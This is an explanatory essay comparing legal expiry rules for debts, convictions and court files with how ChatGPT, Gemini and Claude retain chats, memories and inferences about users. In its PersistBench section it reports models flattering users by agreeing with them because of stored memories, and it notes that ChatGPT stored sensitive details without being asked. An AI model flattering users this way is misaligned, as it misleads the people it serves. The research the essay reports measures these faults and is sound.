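# Laws that make records expire, as a model for how long AI assistants should remember users

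## What does it mean for a record to expire by law?

Many countries set a legal end date for some kinds of information about people. After a set number of years, whoever holds a record of a debt, arrest or conviction must destroy it, close it to most viewers, or stop sharing it or acting on it. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for courts, police forces and credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing histories and sell reports on them to lenders. AI assistants now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next, and most of it has no legal end date.

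Suppose a woman stopped paying her credit card in early 2018 and the bank wrote the debt off. In December 2026 she applies for a car loan, and the lender orders a credit report. The card is not on it, because US law lets credit bureaus report most unpaid accounts for only about seven years, and hers passed that limit in 2025. The bank may still have the debt in its own files, but a lender who relies only on the report will not learn of it.

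Suppose a man spent the autumn of 2024 asking an AI assistant how to stretch a food budget, whether to take a payday loan and how to ask a landlord for two more weeks. The assistant inferred that he was short of money, though he never said so. By December 2026 he has had a good job for over a year. He asks for help with a holiday, and the assistant suggests hostels and night buses because it still relies on that inference. Nobody had to delete the inference by a particular date, and he may not know it exists.

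A record is a stored item about a person's past, such as the woman's default, an arrest, or one of the man's old chats. An inference is a conclusion that a system draws about a person who did not state it, such as "short of money". In *Data retention and the panoptic society*, Blanchette and Johnson (2002) described how organisations get from records to inferences. Once organisations hold enough data of enough different kinds and can match it up, they can "discover" facts that nobody explicitly collected.

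### Four things "forgetting" can mean

People use the word "forgetting" for several quite different treatments of an old item. The practical difference lies in who can still see it.

Deletion removes an item so that nobody can retrieve it. Virginia does this to many juvenile court files. The Code of Virginia's *Expungement of court records* requires the clerk of the juvenile court to destroy, once a year, most files on people who have turned 19 and whose last hearing was at least five years ago. If the court found the person guilty of an offence that it must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the clerk keeps the file until the person is 29. The clerk also keeps the file if the act would have been a felony for an adult. Once the clerk has destroyed a file, the law treats the offence as if it never occurred. Courts and police must answer any inquiry by saying that no record exists,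 and the person may say the same. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Expungement requirements*, officials may keep only non-identifying information, for statistics.

Sealing keeps the record but closes it to most people who could see it before. New York's Clean Slate Act, in force since November 2024, seals most convictions after three years for a misdemeanour and eight for a felony. Ordinary employers and landlords can then no longer see the file. The statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Automatic sealing of convictions*, has seventeen entries for people and purposes still allowed access, including police, prosecutors, firearms licensing officers and agencies that vet people who work with children.

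A law's label does not settle whether a person's record is deleted or only sealed. American lawyers often use "expungement" to mean deletion, but under a Virginia regulation reprinted by the legal database Casemine, police remove an "expunged" record from normal access, seal it and list it in a separate name index, in case a court later orders it reopened.

A reporting or use ban restricts what people may do with an item without removing it. The US credit rule, section 1681c of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, is a reporting ban that binds only credit bureaus. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which then enforced the rule, explained in *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that lenders may still use an old item they know of from elsewhere, and may tell others about their own dealings with a customer. Bureaus may not even hint that they have left an old item out.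 Blanchette and Johnson recount that Equifax, one of the large bureaus, used to mention the seven-year limit in a report only when it believed it had something old and adverse to leave out. An FTC judge found that this broke the law.

British law on "spent" convictions is a use ban. According to the UK government's *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, police keep the details of recordable offences until the person is 100 years old. But once a conviction is spent, an employer in England or Wales may not reject or dismiss someone because of it, unless the job falls under an exception. A newer European Union use ban, for people who have had cancer, began to apply on 20 November 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary *Consumer credits*, each member state sets a period of at most 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers may not use the diagnosis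 for a policy tied to a loan.

Down-weighting makes an item count for less as it ages, without removing it. A lender's scoring formula might take off forty points for a payment missed last month and five for one missed six years ago. Everyone who could see the missed payment at the start can still see it. In a 1972 book on computer databanks, quoted by Blanchette and Johnson, Alan Westin and Michael Baker described a choice between "forgive-and-forget" and "preserve but evaluate" theories of record-keeping. Down-weighting fits the "preserve but evaluate" theory. Westin and Baker thought that society had to make this choice field by field, as a matter of policy, and that the technology did not determine it.

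### The parts of an expiry rule

Whichever treatment a legislature picks, much of the argument is about details. New York's Act took three years to pass, during which legislators debated and changed the waiting time, who could still see the records, and which offences were excluded (Brennan Center, 2025).

A rule must first list the items it covers. New York's rule covers convictions under New York law, so it excludes federal convictions. The US credit rule lists bankruptcies, lawsuits, arrests, paid tax liens and accounts in collection, then adds any other "adverse item of information" apart from criminal convictions. That last category is broad. Blanchette and Johnson cite a 1971 handbook for attorneys that advised bureaus to treat almost everything as adverse, even past addresses, because one creditor may count something against an applicant that another would ignore.

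The clock start is the event from which the holder counts the time until a record expires. New York counts from release from prison, or from sentencing if there was no prison term. Virginia counts from the last hearing. For an unpaid credit card, the seven years begin 180 days after the borrower fell behind. The choice of clock start can decide a case. In *Moran v. Screening Pros* (2019), a bureau had told a landlord in 2010 about a drug charge from 2000 that was dismissed in 2004. The charge could be reported for another year if the clock started at the dismissal, but had expired three years earlier if the clock started when the charge was made. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, counted from the charge.

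Any expiry rule needs to distinguish an event from a status, because a status has no single date. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *Grijalva v. ADP Screening & Selection Services Inc* (2025). Arizona had revoked Tracie Grijalva's nursing assistant licence in 2011, and the federal government had then excluded her from work that its health programmes pay for. In 2020 a company offered her a customer service job, ran a background check through ADP, learned of both facts and withdrew the offer. The judges held that the exclusion was an ongoing status, like an unpaid lien, so ADP could report it for as long as it lasted and for seven years afterwards. They held that ADP could no longer report the revocation, because it was a single event more than seven years old. One of the three judges disagreed about the revocation, and it does seem odd that a bureau may report the exclusion but not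 the reason for it.

The retention period is how long the holder may keep, show or use the item. It is often longer for more serious matters. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of under a year becomes spent twelve months after it ends, while one of more than four years becomes spent seven years after it ends. Many rules also attach conditions. In New York, a new conviction restarts the waiting period for any earlier one that the state has not yet sealed, and a pending charge delays sealing. In England and Wales, a new conviction stops an earlier one from becoming spent until both periods are over, but it does not affect convictions that are already spent. The US credit rule has no such condition, so a default drops off the report whether or not the borrower has since paid or has other defaults.

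Some exceptions exclude whole classes of records, as New York does with sex offences and most of its gravest felonies. Others lift the rule for certain purposes. US credit bureaus may report old items without limit for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays $75,000 or more. Congress last raised those amounts in 1996, so inflation has widened the exception ever since. Blanchette and Johnson thought the earlier, lower thresholds were so easy to meet that they undid much of an otherwise strong right to be forgotten.

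Someone also has to carry out the rule. In New York, the court administration must recheck held-up cases at least every quarter and tell police and prosecutors when it seals a file. It has until November 2027 to get the system running. Until it does, according to the New York Courts, people whose records should already be sealed cannot get the form to demand a manual review. In Britain, an official who discloses a spent conviction outside the course of duty commits a crime. The US credit rule relies more on the credit bureaus to comply and on lawsuits against them, which a person can win only if the breach was negligent or wilful. Grijalva lost on this point. The court found that ADP had broken the law by reporting the revocation, but ruled for ADP because its reading of an unclear statute was not unreasonable.

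### Why legislators write such rules

Parliament stated in the opening words of the *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* that the Act was to rehabilitate people who have gone years without another serious conviction. Blanchette and Johnson found the same idea of a second chance in three areas of American law that scholars had usually treated separately: bankruptcy, juvenile crime records and credit reports. They called it "social forgetfulness" and treated all three as deliberate policy. Bankruptcy wipes out debts so that people can start again. Juvenile law keeps a teenager's offence from following them into adult life. Credit bureaus, whose business relies on the past as a guide to the future, were especially keen on unfavourable information. Without time limits, they would have kept on record much of what bankruptcy and juvenile law had cleared.

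Blanchette and Johnson's more contentious claim is that forgetting benefits society as a whole, and that its defenders should argue for it on that ground. They observed that privacy tends to lose to efficiency or law enforcement when people defend it purely as an individual interest. Bankruptcy relief succeeded, in their account, because it suited creditors too. It gave them one orderly, nationwide way to collect what they could, and it put business people back to work. Their three American examples, picked because forgetting seemed to play a part in them, show that sympathy for the debtor was not enough by itself, though not that reform always needs such an alliance of interests. Blanchette and Johnson also accepted the main argument against forgetting, that people who never have to answer for what they did will not learn responsibility.

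Another reason for making records expire is that old facts go stale. The Ninth Circuit used this language in Grijalva's case, remarking that Congress could have set a time limit if it had wanted her exclusion to "grow stale". Staleness and the second chance usually both support expiry, but they are separate reasons. A lender loses nothing by ignoring a ten-year-old default that doesn't help predict whether someone will repay a loan today. If the default still helps predict repayment, only the second chance can justify ignoring it, and the lender or other borrowers bear the cost.

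Expiry rules also limit the power of whoever holds the file. Privacy law had concentrated on who may see information, and Blanchette and Johnson wanted it to give equal attention to "who gets to retain or discard it". They argued that people who know every act leaves a permanent trace hesitate before doing anything unusual, and that a democracy needs citizens who are willing to act without that hesitation. When records were kept on paper, many were forgotten because filing cabinets filled up, without anyone deciding that they should be. Cheap electronic storage made keeping records the default, though not everywhere. An archivist in Westchester County, New York, told them that the county still had its first book of records, from 1684, but could no longer read its computer tapes from 1977.

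### Expiry dates for digital data

In *Useful Void*, a 2007 working paper, the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger proposed using law and technology to make forgetting the default again. He developed the plan in *Delete* (Princeton University Press, 2009). Anyone saving a file would have to enter an expiry date along with its name and location, and the system would delete the file on that date. Users could change the date whenever they liked, he explained in a talk quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?* The prompt mattered to him as much as the deletion because, according to Blanchette's review of the book, he hoped that choosing a date would remind people that "the value of information is not timeless".

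Critics mostly objected to the mechanism. In a review of *Delete*, Parsons agreed that people and institutions need to get much better at deleting data but opposed laws that would build expiry into every file format and operating system. Pfitzmann, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, thought that no one could make forgetting reliable on a network like the internet. If one party forgets and another does not, the second gains an advantage, so the first would be foolish to forget. This problem is serious for voluntary expiry dates but less serious for a law like the US credit rule, which puts every bureau under the same limit, so none can sell reports for ordinary loans that go back further than its rivals' reports.

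AI memory raises the question again, partly because it turns conversation into records. Schneier, in *Privacy in the Age of Persistence*, argued that society works because conversation is ephemeral and people do not have to justify every word. Someone who asks an assistant about payday loans late at night is talking just as casually, but may leave a record. The assistant's inferences are even harder to fit into the older rules. The man in the example never saved anything called "short of money", so he would not have been asked to set an expiry date for it. It is also unclear when the clock should start. Being short of money is closer to Grijalva's exclusion than to her revocation, since it is a status that lasts until something ends it. Her exclusion would end with a formal reinstatement on a date that anyone could look up, whereas no office records the day a person's money troubles stop.

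## What do AI assistants keep about their users?

An AI assistant's memory is text about the user that the company stores outside the language model and adds to the model's input in later chats. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Chatting does not change them, so the model itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. In the earlier example, the assistant's conclusion that the man was short of money would be stored as a line or two of ordinary text.

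### From one chat to the next

The company stores a chat, and the system then picks out details that might be useful again. Dash, Wu and colleagues found in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) that ChatGPT's model did this during a conversation by sending a short sentence to an internal tool called "bio", which saved it. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the tool saved "User likes Nirvana." Claude also saves details during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude uses the new date in the next conversation.

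When the user opens another chat, the system adds stored text to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it replies. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this step as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of stored statements about the user, q is the new question, and p is the combined text that the model receives. In the simplest design, which many assistants use, M is the entire set. A question about holidays then arrives together with notes on the user's diet, job and debts. Other designs select. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve an answer, and may also use them to word a web search.

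Many people have this feature without having asked for it. Syracuse University told its staff and students that Claude's memory became available to all users, free and paid, in March 2026. It is on by default on consumer plans. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Gemini's memory of past chats was rolling out to free users everywhere except Europe. Google had launched that setting on by default. It now relies on consent for users under EU or UK data protection law.

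Weights do change when a developer trains its next model, and the training data can include users' chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues studied 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train on chats by default. Training has its own settings, separate from memory, so erasing every memory removes nothing from a model already trained on the chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of models already trained or training runs already under way.

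### Chats, saved memories, summaries and safety logs

The chats are the fullest record. They contain the man's question about the payday loan in his own words, with its date.

A saved memory is a single item about the user, stored apart from the chat it came from. Some are saved because the user asked. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example request "Remember that I don't own a car." Google keeps such items until the user deletes them, so a user who later buys a car has to tell Gemini about the change.

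A memory summary is a running profile that the assistant writes from past chats and other sources, which can include the user's email. ChatGPT's newer memory mostly works this way, and OpenAI now calls its list of individual items the legacy version. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on, and that the "Sources" list under an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer. Gemini produces something similar, which Google calls "personalized insights". Claude used to rewrite a summary every day, but for most users it now keeps short files by topic. Users can open, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

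Companies keep safety logs to detect abuse, investigate problems or meet legal duties. The logs include chats that an automated system has flagged and the scores it gave them. Turning memory off does not remove these logs. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of a user's context in "rare, high-risk situations", whatever the memory settings.

Because these stores are separate, deleting something from one often leaves it in another. To remove a remembered fact, a ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, then check the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Google tells Gemini users who have linked their Gmail to delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect Gmail, because Gemini can find it again from either source.

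ChatGPT's summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option. It leaves the original chat, file or email in place, and OpenAI says only that it "reduces future references" to the information. This makes it weaker than Britain's ban on using spent convictions, and closer in effect to down-weighting.

Unlike a clerk's summary of a paper case file, which stays destroyed unless someone writes a new one, a deleted inference may come back automatically. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off, leaves the chats in place and later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The man could delete "short of money" and have it inferred again from his 2024 questions.

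Anthropic limits what enters memory more than the other two do. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics, although users can switch this on. It will not save criminal history, immigration status, government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. Neither list includes being short of money. For somebody with an old conviction, the ban on saving criminal history is stronger than sealing, because the conviction never enters memory. However, the chat where he mentioned it stays in his history, and on a paid plan Claude can search it when he asks about past conversations.

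### How long the companies keep it

The retention periods below are for consumer accounts and come from OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's help pages, as they stood in the second half of 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user chooses; 72 hours for temporary chats | No fixed end date; up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
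| Saved memories | Until the user deletes them; logs of deleted items for up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes the topic or resets memory |
| Memory summary | No fixed end date; up to 30 days after the user turns off "Reference chat history" | No separate period given | Replaced by topics for consumers |
| Effect of deleting only the chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise answers | Memory entries made from it remain |
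| Safety and human review | As long as security or legal duties require | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them | Up to two years for flagged chats; up to seven years for safety classification scores |
| Copies for training | No period given for de-identified chats | No separate period given | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |

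For ChatGPT and Claude, the retention period for a chat usually starts when the user deletes it. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told people who declined to let it train on their chats that they would stay on its "existing 30-day data retention period". According to its help page, the 30 days run from deletion, and a chat that nobody deletes has no stated end date. A credit bureau has to drop an old default whether or not the borrower remembers it, but most assistants leave deletion to users, who have little reason to think about their old chats.

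Gemini's 18-month default is the exception, and it resembles an expiry rule because it applies without any action from the user. If the man had been using Gemini on its default setting, it would have deleted his chats from the autumn of 2024 by the early summer of 2026, before he asked about his holiday. Copies that human reviewers had already seen could have lasted longer, though Google separates those from the user's account. Users can lengthen the period or turn off automatic deletion, and Google can change the default, whereas a credit bureau cannot extend its own seven-year limit.

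Anthropic has a more unusual expiry rule for organisations. An employer that sets a retention period for chats can apply it to its staff's memory entries too, and Claude then deletes any entry that has not been updated within that period. Nobody records when a status like being short of money ends, but this rule lets the system count from the last time the matter came up. That date is a rough substitute, because an update does not prove that the whole entry is still true. The rule also excludes project memory, and Anthropic describes no equivalent for consumers. Businesses that build on its models do better still by default. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company automatically deletes most of the data that passes through its programming interface within 30 days.

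The longest fixed period in the table is seven years, for Anthropic's safety classification scores. This is also the usual limit for an unpaid debt on a US credit report. A score is an automated system's conclusion about a chat. Anthropic keeps the flagged chat itself for up to two years, so if the user has deleted the conversation, the score may outlast it by five years. By then Anthropic may no longer have the words that would show whether the score was right. There is a case for keeping scores longer, since someone who repeatedly tries to misuse a model may do so over several years, and a score reveals much less than a transcript. But a person contesting a score would want the chat to outlast it.

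The terms also change quickly. Anthropic revised its terms in about three months, far less time than New York took to pass its sealing law. In August 2026, its help page described two designs. In the older one, deleting a chat removed its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the newer one, now standard for consumers, entries remain after the chat they came from is deleted. By November, Anthropic had also changed what happens when an organisation switches memory off. In August, this permanently deleted everyone's entries. Now the entries stay, and staff cannot see or delete them until an administrator turns memory back on. During the same months, Anthropic began applying organisations' retention periods to memory, so not all the changes favoured keeping more.

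King and colleagues compared six companies' policies as they stood in May 2025. They classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as deleting them periodically. However, all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Some of the reasons were vague. For example, Meta's policy allowed it to keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests. Important facts were often missing from the main privacy policy, and the researchers had to piece together six documents for OpenAI. The study covers what companies disclosed, and a later section covers whether deletion works as promised.

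### Whether memory feeds advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and shows them to adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats and memory to help choose ads if the user has ad personalisation switched on. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, not the chats or memories. Users can stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory for ads and still keep memory for their answers, in which case ads depend more on the current conversation. If users clear their ads data, OpenAI removes it within 30 days. OpenAI did not include the European Economic Area or Switzerland when it introduced personalised ads.

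OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive conversations, and names personal health, mental health and politics as examples. It does not name debt, though the list may not be complete, and financial companies can advertise if they meet extra conditions. An outdated note that the man is short of money could then affect which loans or discounts he sees advertised, as well as spoiling his holiday suggestions. He would have no obvious way of noticing the effect on the ads.

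Google said in August 2026 that it was not using Gemini chats to show ads and promised to tell users if that changed. That may soon change. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported in December that Google DeepMind was hiring a director to build ads for the Gemini app. The ads would draw on several messages in a chat to infer what someone might buy. The plan concerns the chat in progress, and the job listing does not mean that Google will release the ads. Google has already gone further in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described an October change to the privacy policy that lets insights from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive influence the ads there.

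Anthropic does not describe any use of Claude's memory for advertising. It also says it does not sell users' data, but OpenAI makes the same promise, so that alone would not rule out advertising use.

### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

Help pages describe what an assistant may keep. To find out what ChatGPT had kept, Dash and colleagues relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each user requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

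The researchers searched the files for the message that the "bio" tool returned whenever it changed a memory, then traced each message back to the prompt that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 prompts, so even in these conversations, only about one prompt in eleven produced an entry.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request. Dash and colleagues searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found them behind only 84 entries. This method will have missed requests that used other words. It may also have missed some in other languages, because the trigger words they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in another language. The true share is probably a little lower than 96%, but it would take a great many missed requests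 to make it much lower.

They then had a language model, GPT-4o, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and the kinds the law specially protects, such as health or religion, in 7%. But over half the participants had at least one specially protected item in memory, and 35% had something about their health, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. The labels are fairly rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with the model 74% of the time on average. The 28% also looks low legally, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and every entry belonged to somebody's account.

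Just over half of the entries (52%) held psychological information, meaning something about what the user wanted, felt, believed, intended or knew. Some were intimate, such as one recording that the user had been lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user feared failure in career decisions. But the category is broad, and nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a "desire", which could be as ordinary as a taste for short emails. Agreement between the researchers and the model was much higher here, at 93%.

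Dash and colleagues observed that ChatGPT stored far more goals and intentions than passing emotions, which fits OpenAI's stated aim of keeping durable details. Goals last longer than moods, but someone who wants to pay off a loan or change careers will eventually do so or give up, and the stored entry may not be updated.

For expiry rules, the most important question is how many of the entries were inferences. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each entry with everything the user had written. It judged that 77% restated or paraphrased the user's words. The other 23% went beyond them, with 14% following logically from what the user had written, 5% having weak support and 4% having none. Some of these were probably still accurate, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one borderline case, a man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT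 recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet. The study covered only ChatGPT's older list of separate items. The newer summary continually combines material from many chats and can draw on connected apps, which gives it more opportunity to infer, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured it in the same way.

### What memories do to the answers

A stored fact can distort an unrelated answer. Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench to measure two ways this happens. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of a person's life affects an answer about another, as when details of someone's schooling appear in advice about symptoms. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait makes the model more likely to agree with the user on a question that calls for a neutral answer.

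The benchmark has 200 tests of each kind. Each test gives the model 4 to 16 invented memories and a question. The researchers had one model write candidate tests, rather than collecting them from ordinary use. They tried the candidates on three other models and kept varying the ones that produced the worst answers. They then confirmed the strongest tests on three further models, and people checked that each was realistic. In the final evaluation, 18 models answered every question three times. Another model graded the replies, and one bad reply out of three counted as a failure.

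The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and nearly 98% for flattery. A further 100 tests checked whether models used a memory when the question did call for it, and there the median failure rate was 16.5%. These are the results for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Leakage | Flattery | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
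| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91 | 100 | 12 |

The headline rates count a question as failed if at least one of three replies is bad, so they overstate how often a single reply goes wrong. If each reply to each leakage question had the same independent chance x of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad reply in three would be 1 − (1 − x)³, which equals 53% when x is about 22%. If some questions always caused a failure and the rest never did, x would average 53%. The rate for single replies at the median therefore lies somewhere between 22% and 53%, and the same reasoning puts flattery between 72% and 98%. These rates come from models dating from 2025 or earlier, tested on questions the researchers selected for being difficult. They show that the faults are common under pressure, but they don't measure how often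 an ordinary chat goes wrong.

Memory seems to be all or a large part of the cause. When the researchers swapped memories at random between tests, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level. Switching memory off also substantially reduced flattery but didn't eliminate it, since models tend to agree with users even without memory.

The benefits of memory are harder to measure. Pulipaka and colleagues have the clearest measurement, from an experiment that removed memories before the model saw them if their similarity in meaning to the question fell below a cut-off. With no filtering, models failed to use a helpful memory in about 20% of the tests that needed one. With a strict cut-off, they failed in 97%, because the filter removed nearly all the useful memories too. Memory therefore raised the success rate on questions that depend on knowing the user from about 3% to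 about 80%. The benefit is real but unsurprising, because the researchers wrote these questions so that a model without memory could not answer them well.

It is less clear how much everyday use is like that. Dash and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led ChatGPT to store something and compared its original answer with two others: one to the same prompt without the surrounding conversation, and one to a version with the personal details removed. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for instance, became a general question about strategies for quitting. The answers had much the same meaning each time, and two of the researchers judged roughly nine in ten of the impersonal prompts to be just as useful. The sample is small, and the test removed context from the current chat, not from long-term memory. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT can answer many requests equally well without knowing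 who is asking. Neither study followed real users to see whether memory saved them time or improved their work. Anthropic's launch announcement promised "less re-explaining" but gave no figures.

The same filter that blocked useful memories also cut leakage from 50% to zero and flattery from 88% to 14%. In a gentler method, a second model chose which memories to pass on. This reduced leakage only to 31% and left flattery almost unchanged, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%. In these experiments, every gain in safety reduced usefulness, but the two do not necessarily conflict. Across the 18 models, the ones that leaked least were not consistently the worst at using helpful memories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both.

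Filters of this kind test whether a memory is relevant, and neither of PersistBench's two faults depends on the memory's age. The man's hostels and night buses are a different problem, because his budget is relevant to his holiday and a good filter would let the 2024 note through. To exclude the note, the system would have to consider its age or ask him whether it was still true.

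## How do existing laws set the time limits?

Legislators and judges have set time limits on the use of information about debts, bankruptcies, convictions and cancer diagnoses, ranging from six months to fifteen years. The limits differ partly because the information differs, but also because they came from different sources. The American seven-year limit, for example, came from a trade association, while a German credit bureau ended up with a period that German law had set for a public website.

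### Debts and bankruptcies on US credit reports

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (15 U.S.C. § 1681c), a credit bureau may report a bankruptcy for ten years and most other negative information for seven. The ten years start with the court's order for relief. FTC staff explained that in a voluntary bankruptcy, this is the day the person files, even though the court clears the debts later. Each debt in the bankruptcy keeps its own seven-year limit, so the debts usually leave the report before the bankruptcy does.

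Paying off an overdue credit card debt does not change how long a credit bureau may report it, but payment does affect the limits for some other records. A bureau may report a tax lien, the government's claim on a taxpayer's property, for as long as it remains unpaid and in force, and then for seven years after the taxpayer pays. It may report a court judgment for seven years or the relevant statute of limitations, whichever is longer, but the limit is seven years if the judgment has been paid.

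Medical debts instead have a waiting period before they can be reported. Since a 2018 amendment, a national bureau that knows a debt is a veteran's medical bill has to wait a year before reporting it, and has to drop it once the veteran has paid or settled. The three national bureaus later voluntarily gave everyone similar terms. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's guide *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, they announced in 2022 that they would leave out paid medical debts, those less than a year old and, from 2023, those under $500. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to remove the rest by regulation in January 2025, but a federal judge in Texas struck the regulation down that July.

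The Act bans reporting expired items but not storing them. FTC staff explained that bureaus may therefore keep these items on file if they have safeguards against releasing them in ordinary reports. Even the law's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, described it as stronger than that, telling the Senate in October 1970 that people would have a right to have old adverse information "deleted" from their files. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the Duke Law Journal, quotes his list of the new rights but does not mention the difference.

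The exceptions for large sums give bureaus a reason to keep expired items, because bureaus can still report them in those cases. As first enacted, the exceptions covered loans and life insurance of $50,000 or more and jobs paying $20,000 or more. Proxmire argued that a lender or employer had a right to look further back when so much money was at stake, while the "vast majority" of people would still get a clean slate. In 1970 the median new house in the United States cost about $23,000, so very few home loans came near the threshold. New houses now typically cost over $400,000 and the loan threshold is $150,000, so an exception written for unusually large loans covers most new mortgages.

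### A payment missed in March 2020

Suppose a borrower first misses a credit card payment on 1 March 2020 and never catches up, and the bank later writes the debt off as a loss (a "charge-off"). The seven years start 180 days after 1 March, on 28 August 2020. The statute bans reporting items more than seven years old, so the charge-off can appear in a report dated 28 August 2027 but not in an ordinary report after that. By then, the missed payment is almost seven and a half years old.

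In December 2027 the borrower applies for a $20,000 car loan, and the bureau must leave the charge-off out of its report. The same month, he applies to another lender for a $160,000 mortgage. The bureau may report the charge-off to that lender, even twenty years later, if it still has the record. The statute does not require the bureau to keep or report it.

What happens to the debt in the meantime mostly makes no difference to this date, but it can create new records with clocks of their own:

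| What happens after 1 March 2020 | Last date for ordinary reports |
|---|---|
| The account stays overdue, but the bank never charges it off or starts collection | 1 March 2027 |
| The bank charges it off | 28 August 2027 |
| The bank charges it off, and the borrower pays in full in 2023 | 28 August 2027 |
| The bank charges it off and sells the debt to a collector in 2024 | 28 August 2027 |
| The bank also wins a court judgment on 1 June 2022 | The judgment: 1 June 2029, or later if the statute of limitations is longer |
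| The borrower also files for bankruptcy on 1 June 2023 | The bankruptcy: 1 June 2033 |

A person who thinks of this as one debt may therefore find records of it on a report for thirteen years. That period can grow longer if the borrower agrees to a new repayment plan and then falls behind on it, because, according to FTC staff, a bureau may treat the agreement as a new account with its own seven years.

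The 180-day rule dates from 1996. Before that, the time limit in the U.S. Code ran from the date a lender placed an account for collection or charged it off, and the lender decided when to do either. Congress tied the start date to the borrower's first missed payment instead. Lenders must now give the bureau the month and year of that payment, and the date the bureau learned of the debt doesn't affect the limit. This is a useful precedent for AI memory because it took control of the start date away from a party that might prefer the record to last. Anthropic's rule for organisations, which counts from a memory entry's last update, leaves that control with the system that writes the updates.

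### Where seven years came from

The Senate passed Proxmire's bill on 6 November 1969 with a seven-year limit already in it, and fourteen years for bankruptcies (Congressional Record, 1969). A subcommittee of the House of Representatives opened hearings on its own, more comprehensive bill only in March 1970, as a Federal Reserve staff memo of that month shows (Cardon, 1970, *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*). These dates don't fit well with a common account of the seven years, in which the House considered limits of three, seven and fourteen years, the Senate wanted a vaguer "reasonable period", and the two compromised on seven.

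The two chambers compromised on the Act as a whole. Late in 1970 the Senate attached it to a bill about bank records and secret foreign accounts, and the House negotiators accepted it with changes, although some House members resented the manoeuvre. The life insurance threshold, at least, rose from $25,000 to $50,000 after the Senate's 1969 vote, but the seven- and fourteen-year limits did not change. Earlier drafts may well have contained a "reasonable period", but the Senate's text already specified seven years before bargaining with the House began.

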